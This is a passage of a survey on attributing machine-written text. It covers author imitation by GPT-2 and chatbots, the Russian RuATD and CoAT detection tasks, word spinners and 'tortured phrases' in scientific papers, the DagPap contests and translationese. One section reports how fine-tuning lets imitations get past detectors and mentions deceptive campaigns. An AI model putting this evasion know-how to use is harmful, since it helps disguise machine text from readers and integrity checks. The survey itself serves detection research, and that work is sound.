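The sum runs over every possible content c. The first factor is how often author a writes about that content, and the second is how likely a is to express it in the words of text t. Suppose 90% of one blogger's posts and 10% of another's are about football. If a football post is in a completely neutral style, so that both bloggers are equally likely to write it once the subject is fixed, it is nine times as probable from the first blogger. A classifier trained on ordinary posts learns only from the product of the two factors.

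GPT-2 learned both subject and style from its targets. Jones and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts words into topics and found that the imitations resembled the real posts in subject, more so for blogs than for tweets. The resemblance grew with the number of posts used in fine-tuning. The share of imitations credited to the right person did not clearly rise in the same way, which suggests that subject was not the only cause of those attributions. They also retrained the classifiers on stylometric features alone, and the results changed little or not at all.

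That second test is good evidence against a pure subject effect, but it has two weaknesses. First, it left out BERT, because nobody can remove the subject from the features BERT learns. Second, some bloggers may have been recognisable by the length of their posts, which GPT-2 did not have to learn. Jones and colleagues set the length of each version's texts to match the average post of the person it imitated, and their stylometric features included raw counts, such as the number of capital letters, which grow with length.

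Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, came closer to measuring the effect of subject matter. They used news, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary authors. In one condition, a model received a short summary of a real text and five examples of its author's writing. In the other, it received only the summary, which gave the text's content but no example of the author's style. The score was how often a classifier trained on human texts ranked the author among its five most likely candidates.

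| Texts | Candidates | Summary only | Summary and five examples | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 84–88% | 86–93% | 10% |
| Emails | 150 | 27–29% | 56–62% | 3% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 19% | 26–36% | 5% |
| Blogs | 100 | 16–20% | 38–44% | 5% |

The ranges cover the four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that Wang and colleagues ran in both conditions. In news, text from a model given none of a journalist's writing was credited to that journalist almost as often as text from a model given examples, probably because each journalist covered a different beat. In blogs and emails, the examples roughly doubled the score, so style mattered there. The 2022 study's targets also included bloggers, which makes it more plausible that GPT-2 had captured some of their style, although a large share of the result could still be due to subject matter.

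### What imitation does to a model's own marks

Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, and most of the marks by which people recognise its writing seem to survive. Wang and colleagues ran their imitations through GPTZero, a commercial detector, which classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. For any type of text, it classified at most 17% of GPT-4o's imitations as human, and between 19% and 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. They suspect that the difference is due more to the detector's familiarity with GPT than to Gemini's skill.

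*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some features that normally separate human from machine text point the opposite way when a model imitates a personal style.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can remove far more of the signs of machine writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors. Pangram, another detector, flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on one author's complete works at a time, Pangram flagged 3% of the passages. Readers' preferences also changed, which Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute partly to the disappearance of quirks such as clichés. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred a human's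 writing to a prompted model's 83% of the time, but to a fine-tuned model's only about 38% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model on many people's writing can also make its output harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets by various users. A detector trained on the model's output was 99.9% accurate before fine-tuning and 71.6% accurate afterwards, even though it was given new training texts from the fine-tuned version. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

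Another of their results matters more for naming a specific model. A detector trained on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets did no better than guessing on the fine-tuned version's. So the fine-tuned version's tweets still had distinctive marks, but these were weaker than ordinary GPT-4o's and different from them, and a detector could learn them well only from samples of that version. Dawkins and colleagues point out that someone running a deceptive campaign would be unlikely to share the model.

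Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models imitate users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after several kinds of adjustment, a classifier could distinguish the replies from human ones with 70–80% accuracy. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect but others easier, especially those without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant.

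Fine-tuning may mostly remove the polished manner that companies train into their chatbots, which would fit all three studies. It would then have less effect on a model that never had this manner. Pagan and colleagues did find that assistant models gained more from fine-tuning. GPT-2 never had that chatbot training, so the drop from 97% to 3% may be weak evidence about the imitations of 2022. Jones and colleagues did not test whether those imitations were still recognisable as GPT-2's work.

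They recommended that anyone attributing texts to people also run a detector for machine text, but warned that such detectors often work only for the models and platforms they were trained on. The later results support this advice for imitations made by prompting, but make it much less reassuring for imitations by fine-tuned chatbots, which are the most likely to get past the detector and reach a classifier that can only choose among people.

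## The Russian shared task that mixed translation, paraphrase and generation

The Russian Artificial Text Detection task of 2022, or RuATD, was a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem with the same data. *Findings of the RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection in Russian*, by the organisers Shamardina, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), describes the competition. The data had one label for all human writers and one for each of thirteen models, all now long obsolete. Some of the models translated, and others paraphrased, simplified, summarised or wrote freely. The organisers asked teams to name the model, not the kind of tool, but most of the models did only one of these jobs, so the results bear on attribution both to a kind of generator and to a specific model.

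### Thirteen models and six jobs

| Job | Models | How the program chose words | Tokens allowed | Texts (half human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | OPUS-MT, M-BART50, M2M-100 | Beam search | 5–25 | 35,860 |
| Back-translation | OPUS-MT, M-BART50, M2M-100 | Beam search | 5–25 | 35,588 |
| Paraphrase | mT5-Small, mT5-Large, ruT5-Base-Multitask, ruGPT2-Large, ruGPT3-Large | Top-p, 0.9 | 5–25 | 44,298 |
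| Simplification | mT5-Large, ruT5-Large, ruGPT3-Small, ruGPT3-Medium, ruGPT3-Large | Top-p, 0.9 | 10–30 | 44,700 |
| Summarising | M-BART, ruT5-Base | Beam search | 15–60 | 17,164 |
| Free generation | ruGPT3-Small, ruGPT3-Medium, ruGPT3-Large | Top-p, 0.95 | 85–400 | 37,499 |

The total is about 215,000 texts. In beam search, a program develops several candidate sentences in parallel (five in this case) and outputs the most probable one, so the output isn't random. Back-translation means translating a Russian text into another language and then back into Russian.

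The translation models translated English, French and Spanish sentences from two collections of sentence pairs, and the Russian halves of the pairs served as the human texts for this task. For the other tasks, the models started mainly from Russian texts: news, Wikipedia, twentieth-century diaries, the Russian National Corpus, social media posts and planning documents from the economics ministry. The organisers discarded duplicates, empty outputs, outputs that copied the input and texts outside the length limits. They kept a translation only if a language-identification program identified it as Russian with more than 90% confidence.

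The organisers used nine of the thirteen models for only one job, counting back-translation as translation and simplification as a separate job. The exceptions were mT5-Large and the three sizes of ruGPT3, and even these did not have the same weights for every job. The organisers fine-tuned ruGPT3-Large for simplification, used it without fine-tuning for free generation, and produced its paraphrases with an existing library of paraphrasing models. The label "ruGPT3-Large" therefore covers at least two versions of the model and probably three.

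### The two contests

Thirty systems entered the contest to tell human texts from machine-written ones, and eight entered the contest to name the source.

| | Human or machine | Which of 14 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 83.0% | 65.0% |
| Organisers' fine-tuned BERT | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Organisers' word-frequency classifier | 64.2% | 44.3% |
| Crowd workers | 66.7% | not tested |
| Always answering "human" | 50% | 50% |

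In the 14-way contest, the word-frequency classifier did worse than a program that always answered "human". The winner's 65.0% accuracy is hard to interpret because half of the texts were human. If the winner recognised 83% of the human texts, it named the right model for 47% of the machine-written ones, but if it recognised 90%, it named the right model for 40%. Guessing at random among the thirteen models would be right about 8% of the time.

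Every entry that beat the organisers' BERT used fine-tuned relatives of BERT. Maloyan, Nutfullin and Ilyushin (2022) describe the entry that won the human-or-machine contest in *DIALOG-22 RuATD Generated Text Detection*. They fine-tuned five models five times each, every time on a different four-fifths of the training texts. They used the predictions for the remaining fifths to fit a logistic regression that weighted the five models. The combination scored 83.0%, while the best single model scored 81.7%. In the 14-way contest they used a single model and came fourth with 62.9%. The winner, Pavel Posokhov, also used a single model. Some teams added countable features such as punctuation and reading ease, but these helped little, and none of the top three entries in either contest used them.

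For the human evaluation, the organisers recruited workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, and gave them a training task first. Three to five people judged each text, and the organisers used the majority vote. They threw out votes from people who failed more than half of the control questions or spent less than 15 seconds on a page of five texts. The remaining workers were still less accurate than most of the programs.

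Shamardina and colleagues contrast the best score of 83% with the 97% from the 2020 study of English news, and attribute the difference mainly to length. The Russian texts averaged 31 words, and the English ones 432. In support, they report that the best programs could exceed 95% on texts of more than 23 words, which made up about a quarter of the collection. But free generation and summarising also account for a quarter of the collection, and they are the only jobs whose texts were usually that long. The 95% figure may therefore partly reflect how easy freely generated text was to detect at any length.

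### Which jobs were easiest to detect

In *CoAT*, Shamardina, Saidov and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection to about 246,000 texts and broke the results down by job and by model. They trained separate detectors for each job to tell human texts from machine-written ones. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that used sequences of one to three words, and of ruRoBERTa, a Russian version of RoBERTa, which did best on every job.

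| Job | Average tokens | Word sequences | ruRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 15 | 55.7% | 67.7% |
| Back-translation | 16 | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| Simplification | 21 | 66.0% | 84.7% |
| Summarising | 31 | 70.3% | 88.4% |
| Free generation | 99 | 93.8% | 99.8% |

The text of the CoAT paper gives 62.1% as the best result on translations, and a later study repeats that figure. But in the paper's results table, 62.1% is the score of the weakest of the four fine-tuned detectors.

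Shamardina, Saidov and colleagues suggest that a translator or paraphraser has less room for error because the input fixes what the output must mean. A free generator can repeat itself or invent things, and a detector can learn to recognise these errors. Length probably also helped detectors in the free-generation set, where the machine-written texts averaged 90 words and the human ones 65.

Length cannot explain the low score on translations, since paraphrases were just as short. Back-translation is an even closer comparison, because the same three models produced both kinds of text, at about the same length and with the same beam search, but detection was 14 percentage points more accurate for back-translation. A text translated twice may contain more errors. The source texts also differed. Those for back-translation included news, diaries and official documents, while those for translation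 came only from the two collections of sentence pairs. Many of the human sentences in those collections were presumably translations too, which would make them harder to distinguish from machine translations.

The detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Those trained only on ministry documents, diaries or social media posts sometimes did little better than guessing on other kinds of text. Detectors trained on one size of ruGPT3 did worse on larger sizes, and training on the largest gave the most consistent results.

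### Which models the classifiers could name

In the 14-way test, ruRoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.52. Its F1 was 0.88 for human texts but ranged from 0.12 to 0.78 across the models. These scores alone do not show whether it recognised the models themselves or only the tasks they were used for.

The number of texts by each model allows a partial check. Suppose a classifier identifies every paraphrase as a paraphrase but cannot tell the five paraphrasers apart. It gets its best F1 for ruGPT2-Large by crediting that model with every paraphrase. ruGPT2-Large wrote 5,626 of the 22,838 machine paraphrases, so precision would be 0.25 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.40. A classifier that scores higher must be able to tell ruGPT2-Large from the other paraphrasers to some extent. The third column below gives this ceiling for each of the eight models that did only one job in CoAT.

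| Model | Its job | Highest F1 from knowing only the job | Actual F1, ruRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruT5-Base | Summarising | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| M-BART | Summarising | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| ruGPT2-Large | Paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| mT5-Small | Paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| ruT5-Base-Multitask | Paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| OPUS-MT | Translation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| M2M-100 | Translation | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| ruT5-Large | Simplification | 0.36 | 0.12 |

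The scores for four of the eight models exceeded the ceiling, so ruRoBERTa had evidently learned something about those models beyond the task each performed. The scores for the other four don't show this, but they don't show that those models were unrecognisable either, since ruRoBERTa may have mistaken many of their texts for human writing rather than another model's. This is especially likely for the translation models, whose texts were the hardest to distinguish from human ones.

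ruRoBERTa scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on the three sizes of ruGPT3, while knowing only which task each text came from could not have produced more than about 0.47 for any of them. It could therefore tell the sizes apart fairly well. On TuringBench, by contrast, classifiers struggled to separate the sizes of GPT-2 and of GROVER. The CoAT paper does not explain the difference or test how much of it comes from the models' size rather than from other differences between them.

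Neither paper includes a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a classifier mistakes each source for each other source, so readers can't tell which models were confused with one another or how often the confusions stayed within a family. The design allows a few inferences. Only the ruGPT3 models wrote machine texts of 85 tokens or more, and detectors almost never confused those texts with human ones. When ruRoBERTa named the wrong source for a freely generated text, it therefore probably stayed within the family and named another size of ruGPT3. Many of the errors on translations must have been human labels. ruT5-Large's very low score could mean that its simplifications resembled those of the other four simplifiers, or that they passed for human. Crowd workers did take its texts for human about two-thirds of the time, but they did the same with ruGPT2-Large's, which ruRoBERTa recognised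 much better.

### When the model gives away the job

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, points out that the generator in CoAT changes with the type of task, so the corpus cannot separate their effects. The confounding is only partial, because some models were used for more than one task, and CoAT's counts show roughly how strong it is. (The counts include summaries as well as translations by M-BART50, although the paper's description of the corpus mentions only M-BART and ruT5-Base as summarisers.) Guessing each model's most common task would be right for 80% of the machine texts, compared with 37% for always guessing free generation, the most common task overall.

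Knowing the job helps less in identifying the model. Someone who knew only the job and always named the model that had done most of it would be right for 34% of the machine texts, compared with 20% for always answering "ruGPT3-Large". So a classifier could get some of its score for naming models just by sorting texts by job.

Shamardina, Saidov and colleagues state that their length limits removed length as a way to distinguish texts. The limits keep lengths roughly similar within each job, but they also make length a very good clue to the job, one a classifier could use without studying the writing. A machine text of more than 60 tokens can only be free generation, and one of fewer than ten can only be a translation or a paraphrase. Beam search also marks a text as a translation or a summary, since every other job used top-p sampling. The results of Tay and colleagues suggest that classifiers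 can detect such settings from the wording. Subject matter is another clue, because the collection contains no translations or summaries of social media posts.

Some features of a text can indicate both the task and the model that performed it. Maloyan and colleagues reproduce a sample Russian sentence by M-BART50 that means roughly "You cannot be in the oven and in the myulin". It is evidently a translation of a French proverb about being at the oven and the mill at the same time. M-BART50 failed to translate *moulin*, the word for mill, and produced a non-word that begins with a Cyrillic letter and continues in Latin ones. A classifier might learn to associate such words with M-BART50. But M-BART50 would have had little occasion to make this mistake if it had only summarized Russian articles, and if another translation model made it too, such words would be evidence of translation rather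 than of M-BART50.

### The missing family score

Neither RuATD nor CoAT has a published score for identifying the generator family. Merging model labels, as in the earlier example with two models per family, cannot produce one, because some labels belong to several families. A text attributed to ruGPT3-Large might be a paraphrase, a simplification or a freely generated text. A confusion matrix between models would therefore not be enough unless it also recorded which task produced each text.

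The researchers evidently had that record, because they built a separate test for every job. A classifier would be easy to train on the job labels and would probably do well on machine-written texts, since their length is a strong clue to the job. On the full collection, it would also have to separate human from machine-written texts, and any mistake there would make its label wrong. The best accuracy on that simpler question was 83.0% in RuATD and 87.6% in CoAT, so a similar classifier would be unlikely to do much better with more labels to choose from.

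### What a clean design would need

Separating the two kinds of attribution requires every model to do every job on the same source texts. Thirteen models and five jobs (counting back-translation as translation) make 65 combinations, of which RuATD contains 18. Each source text would need a Russian and a foreign-language version, so that a model could translate the foreign version, paraphrase or summarise the Russian one, and continue the Russian one's opening sentence. Length limits and sampling settings would need to be the same for all jobs. As in TuringBench, all texts derived from one source would have to stay in the same part of the data.

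Using one model for several tasks was impractical in 2022 because models were specialised. Fine-tuning a translator to write news stories would have changed the model whose style the researchers wanted to study. Chatbots can do several tasks without such fine-tuning, and later experiments have used one model in this way.

A complete set of combinations of models and tasks would allow a direct test of what a classifier had learned. For example, model A might only translate in the training data while model B only paraphrases. A classifier that has learned only to tell translation from paraphrase will always name the right model if the test texts follow the same pattern, and always the wrong one if A and B swap tasks. A classifier that recognises the models themselves will be right in both cases. With more models and tasks, researchers could train on four tasks and test on the fifth, or test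 a family classifier on models missing from its training data.

RuATD already contains small parts of such a design. Five models simplified texts from the same kinds of sources, with the same length limits and sampling setting, so a classifier's score on those texts alone would measure how well it recognised the model. The ruGPT3 models did two or three jobs each, so a classifier could be trained on their simplifications and tested on their free writing, although the fine-tuning for simplification would complicate the comparison. Neither paper includes these tests.

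Even with the model and the task fixed, the wording of the instruction can change a text. Kirichenko had models from four different lines write Russian texts for 45 tasks, each with three versions of the instructions, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Kirichenko then compared texts by the same model for the same task, using four measures of how machine-like a text is. Changing the instructions moved three of the scores in one direction and the fourth, given by a language model acting as a judge, in the other. The study did not try to identify the model or job behind a text, but its results suggest that a clean comparison should use several wordings of each instruction, because otherwise a classifier may learn to recognise the prompt.

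## Recognising paraphrasing software in student work and scientific papers

The paraphrasers in the Russian data were neural language models. Students and scientists who want to disguise copied text have often used a cruder tool, the *word spinner*, which replaces words with synonyms largely without regard to context. Spun text can be so odd that a reader recognises it from a single phrase. Even so, an experiment with two spinners suggests that a classifier trained to recognise paraphrase may mostly learn to recognise one program.

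### How spinning produces tortured phrases

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) describe SpinBot, a website that has existed since at least January 2011 and rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. When they entered "The road to hell is paved with good intentions", one run returned "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals". The synonyms vary from run to run, so "big data" could become "enormous data", "huge data" or "large data".

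Replacing words with synonyms one at a time makes everyday prose clumsy, but it does more damage to technical terms, whose words have a fixed meaning only in combination. A program that looks up "random" and "forest" separately may turn "random forest" into "arbitrary timberland". Similarly, "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor" and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Cabanac and colleagues named these *tortured phrases*. Lay, Lentschat and Labbé (2022), in *Investigating the detection of Tortured Phrases in Scientific Literature*, add "ghostly grouping" for spectral clustering and "Joined together states" for the United States.

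### Searching the literature for them

Cabanac and colleagues came across their first tortured phrases by chance and used them to find others. In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, for 30 of these phrases. The journal with the most matching articles was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, published by Elsevier. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles.

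At first the researchers suspected translation, rewriting or free generation, but did not know which. They ran a detector for GPT-2's writing on 389 of the journal's quickly accepted abstracts, and 81% scored 0.9 or more out of 1. Only 3% of a large sample of Elsevier abstracts from 2021 scored that high. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts translated into English by Google Translate also did, so a high score could not distinguish generation from translation. The researchers learned more by entering the correct technical terms into SpinBot, which returned the tortured versions they had found in print.

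The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website run by Cabanac and others, has searched for such phrases since March 2021. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that its list has grown to more than 7,000 expressions, which it looks for in about 130 million articles. Many of the additions come from readers who recognise mangled terms from their own fields.

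Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, put the number of flagged papers at 11,945 in October 2023. In The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), the screener's makers said they had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, and that the screener had been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing had withdrawn nearly 100 conference papers, one of which used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" to mean smart grids and smart homes.

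A single match is weak evidence of paraphrasing software. The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, last updated in June 2026, lists only articles with five or more phrases or at least one obvious one, and these make up 3% of articles with any match. If the listed articles still number at least 19,000, more than 600,000 articles contain at least one phrase. Many of those matches probably don't come from paraphrasing software, since an expression such as "enormous information" can be legitimate. An article about tortured phrases will also match, as *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) notes of itself, so a person checks the matches before anyone treats a paper as problematic. The same article stresses that these phrases are not the mistakes of people writing in a second language.

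### What a match reveals about the tool

A paper full of tortured phrases has very probably been through a program that replaces words one by one, but the phrases are rarely enough to identify the program. Any tool with a thesaurus might turn "random" into "arbitrary", and Cabanac and colleagues showed that SpinBot can produce the phrases but did not rule out other spinners. Several other websites also advertise that they run on SpinBot's software, so even if we were certain that the software was SpinBot's, we would not know which service the writer had used.

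Sometimes even the kind of tool is in doubt. In one paper from the Elsevier journal, a passage copied from another article's abstract had "Cable News Network (CNN)" in place of "convolutional neural networks". Cabanac and colleagues thought that either a rewriting tool or back-translation could have produced the passage. Tortured phrases also don't show that a chatbot was used, because, as Retraction Watch notes, they are older than the AI technology that people now tend to blame for bad papers.

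The screener can identify the specific program in other cases. It has a separate detector for SCIgen, a program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2005 to produce spoof papers, and it has found more than 280 papers written entirely by SCIgen. SCIgen builds its papers from its own stock of sentences, which are unlikely to appear in another program's output, whereas different paraphrasing programs can use the same synonyms.

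A list of known phrases also misses phrases nobody has reported, and attempts to find new ones automatically have had mixed results. Lay and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise five-word sequences containing a tortured phrase. It had an F1 of 0.92 for those sequences, but the same phrases could occur in both the training and test data. A neural classifier tested only on phrases it had not seen scored 0.68, even with equal numbers of tortured and normal sequences.

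Martel and colleagues used SciBERT, a relative of BERT trained on scientific text. They hid each word in turn and had the model predict it from the surrounding words. If the actual word was improbable, they flagged the whole noun phrase around it. This method found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. A specialist still has to check the results, because the method also flagged legitimate terms such as "brain tumor".

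### One label for two spinners

In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise spun paragraphs without a list of phrases or a copy of the original. They spun the text with SpinBot and a second commercial tool, SpinnerChief, which lets users choose how many words it tries to replace. The test paragraphs came from Wikipedia, scientific preprints and 50 theses by students at a Czech university who were learning English.

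Wahle and colleagues trained all the classifiers on about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of them spun by a single tool, SpinBot, and the rest unchanged. They kept SpinnerChief for testing, partly because buying training data from many paid services would have cost too much. They hoped for a classifier that would work on any spinner.

The table gives averages over the three sources for the best classifier, Longformer (a relative of BERT built for long texts), and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The bottom row is for the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and shows how much of a set of documents copied from Wikipedia it matched to existing text. It matched 99% before the documents were spun.

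| | SpinBot | SpinnerChief, higher setting | SpinnerChief, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words replaced | Similar to higher setting | 19% | 13% |
| F1, Longformer | 99.7% | 73.4% | 69.9% |
| F1, DistilBERT | 98.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Text matched by Turnitin | 30% | 50% | 75% |

Longformer averaged 71.6% across both SpinnerChief settings. In small online quizzes, people averaged 78.4% accuracy on SpinBot's texts and 65.6% on SpinnerChief's. In the SpinnerChief quiz, 32 people recruited among researchers on academic integrity judged ten excerpts, six of which were spun. They did only a little better than the 60% they would have scored by answering "spun" every time.

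Longformer's drop from 99.7% on SpinBot to 71.6% on SpinnerChief is partly due to the texts themselves. People, who had no training on SpinBot's output in particular, also did worse on SpinnerChief, by 13 percentage points compared with Longformer's 28. SpinnerChief may choose more natural synonyms. For example, it changed "financial demandingness" to "economic demandingness", whereas SpinBot changed "mathematically rigorous" to "numerically thorough".

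Longformer's score most likely dropped because it had learned which substitutions SpinBot makes. The number of replaced words explains little of the drop. At the higher setting, SpinnerChief replaced about as many words as SpinBot did, but Longformer scored only 3.5 points higher than at the default setting. Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the drop either, because Longformer did worst on SpinnerChief's versions of Wikipedia paragraphs, the kind of text it had been trained on.

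The spun text in the training data was labelled "paraphrased", but the classifier learned something closer to "spun by SpinBot". A test on more SpinBot text could not have exposed the difference, and its score of 99.7% would have looked like near-perfect recognition of paraphrased text in general. A general classifier for spun text may still be possible. To find out, researchers would have to train on several spinners and test on one left out of the training data. Training a classifier to tell SpinBot from SpinnerChief would also be useful, but this study did not attempt it.

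Spinners appeal to plagiarists because they can hide copied text from Turnitin. SpinnerChief's higher setting hid more of the copied text than its default setting did, but it also made the spinning slightly easier for Longformer to recognise.

### Two contests on scientific papers

The DagPap22 and DagPap24 contests were collaborations between Elsevier and academic researchers. *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which teams labelled 21,310 excerpts "real" or "fake". About 69% were fake. That label covered SpinBot paraphrases, machine summaries, text that GPT-Neo or GPT-3 had generated from the first sentence of an abstract, and excerpts from retracted papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Nobody knew for certain how the retracted papers had been produced.

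The organisers reported the accuracy of a simple word-frequency classifier separately for each type of text. The table gives both scores for types that had two sets.

| Type of text | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fake | 100%, 99.9% |
| SpinBot paraphrases | Fake | 98.9% |
| Retracted papers | Fake | 97.0% |
| Generated by GPT-3 | Fake | 95.5% |
| Generated by GPT-Neo | Fake | 87.3%, 74.0% |
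| Human writing | Real | 57.4%, 57.3% |

The classifier labelled over 40% of the human texts fake, so its high scores on fake texts are partly due to a bias towards that label. It still recognised SpinBot's texts more often than GPT-3's or GPT-Neo's. Kashnitsky and colleagues attribute this to tortured phrases, which a classifier can detect by counting words. The summaries were easy to recognise because most opened with stock phrases such as "In this paper, the authors".

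The organisers also back-translated some excerpts, for example through German, but left out the results rather than label them fake, because they looked almost identical to the originals. "Fake" in this contest therefore meant text that a machine had changed noticeably, and the scores don't measure how well entrants could detect an author's use of a good translator.

The best teams in the contest had F1 scores above 99%, but Kashnitsky and colleagues concluded that publishers could not rely on such detectors. Rosati, who led the winning team, had found that a detector trained on the contest data scored 99.6% there and only 31.4% on the SynSciPass collection, which labels texts by the kind of tool used. The same type of classifier, trained on SynSciPass instead, had an F1 of 96.9% for paraphrase, 97.4% for free generation and 96.2% for translation.

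The 96.9% score for the paraphrase family is probably too high. Rosati discarded any machine-written passage that was more than 10% similar to its original, which removed light paraphrases. The training and test passages also came from the same three paraphrasers, including SpinBot. Rosati tried leaving out a free generator, which gave the poor results for BLOOM described earlier, but did not try leaving out a paraphraser. The results of Wahle and colleagues suggest that this would have lowered the score too.

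### Labelling every word

For the second contest, described in *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*, Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues (2024) altered about a quarter of the text in 30,000 articles. Teams had to label each word as human, synonym-replaced, ChatGPT or summarised. This is closer to how people use writing tools, since an author may run only some passages of a paper through a program.

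Each machine label stood for one program. A script replaced about 75% of the eligible words with random synonyms from a standard language toolkit, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the text, and a small model called T5 summarised it. T5's outputs were between 80% and 120% as long as the originals, so it is debatable whether they were summaries. All three labels arguably describe kinds of rewriting, and a classifier could score perfectly by recognising the three programs without learning anything general about paraphrasing or summarising.

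The top four of 28 teams scored above 99%, and the winner scored 99.54%. The organisers' fine-tuned SciBERT scored 87%, and labelling everything human would have scored 36%. Chamezopoulos and colleagues published only overall scores, so it isn't known which label was hardest. The score was a macro-F1, calculated for each article and then averaged, so a team that scored above 99% is unlikely to have done very badly on any one label. If all four labels had counted equally, the winner would have scored at least 98% on each.

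*Papilusion at DAGPap24* (Andreev, Shirnin and colleagues, 2024), a paper by one of the competing teams, argues that the task was too easy. The team's entry scored 89.83% in the contest and 99.46% after they fixed a bug that had cut off part of the text. A version with all twelve layers of the pretrained network frozen during training still scored 90.66%. The team suspects that synonym replacement distorted the vocabulary so much that the altered text was easy to detect. The contest's script was more aggressive than the commercial spinner SpinnerChief. If half the words in a text were eligible, the script would have replaced over a third of them, compared with 13–19% for SpinnerChief.

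### Paraphrase by language models

A chatbot can use the context of a whole passage when it paraphrases, so it can keep a technical term such as "random forest" and rebuild the sentence around it. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) treats paraphrase as a combination of different linguistic changes and gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have no words in common. A spinner that replaces one word at a time could not turn one into the other.

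Wahle reports that models trained on these types of change identified plagiarism from Wikipedia with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people. For plagiarised scientific preprints, the figures were 66.5% and 55.7%. These results show that the near-perfect scores from SpinBot and the DagPap contests are a poor guide to how well paraphrase can be detected in general. They don't measure how much harder a chatbot's paraphrases are to detect than a spinner's, because the source texts were different.

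Paraphrases are also less likely than freely generated texts to share a stable style, because much of their wording and structure may come from the original authors. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that AI editors, unlike AI writers, have no consistent stylometric footprint.

Chatbots leave some traces in scientific writing. Words such as "commendable", "intricate" and "meticulously" became disproportionately common in papers published in 2023, and Chamezopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate by Andrew Gray that at least 60,000 papers, slightly over 1% of all articles, showed signs of ChatGPT. These words are ordinary English, so they are weak evidence about any single paper. An excess of them suggests that a chatbot was used, but not whether it paraphrased, translated or invented the text. A tortured phrase such as "arbitrary timberland" does suggest paraphrasing by a tool, though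 it doesn't identify which one.

Spinners did not disappear as soon as chatbots arrived. Of the papers the screener had flagged by October 2023, 1,278 had appeared that year, although some of their authors may have written them well before. If matches become rarer in new papers, plagiarists may have switched to better software.

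## Recognising machine translation, its source language and the translator

A spinner's output often looks odd, but a good machine translator's seldom does. The back-translated excerpts left out of DagPap22, for example, did not look odd. Recognising machine translation therefore depends on statistical traces that most readers would miss. These traces can also show which language a text was translated from, but they are much weaker evidence of which program translated it.

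### What marks a translated text

Even a good human translation differs measurably from text written directly in the same language. Linguists call such translated text *translationese*. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016) explains that Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986 for a statistical effect of the source language, not for bad translation. Zhang (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, lists its usual characteristics as simplification, normalisation (keeping to the most typical patterns of the target language) and explicitation (spelling out what the original left implicit). *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that Chinese text translated from English had a less varied vocabulary than text originally written in Chinese.

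Classifiers can detect these differences. In *Found in Translation* (2017), classifiers separated original from human-translated English and French with over 95% accuracy. They counted function words (such as "the" and "of") or sequences of three parts of speech, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. Such classifiers do much worse when the subject, genre or source language changes.

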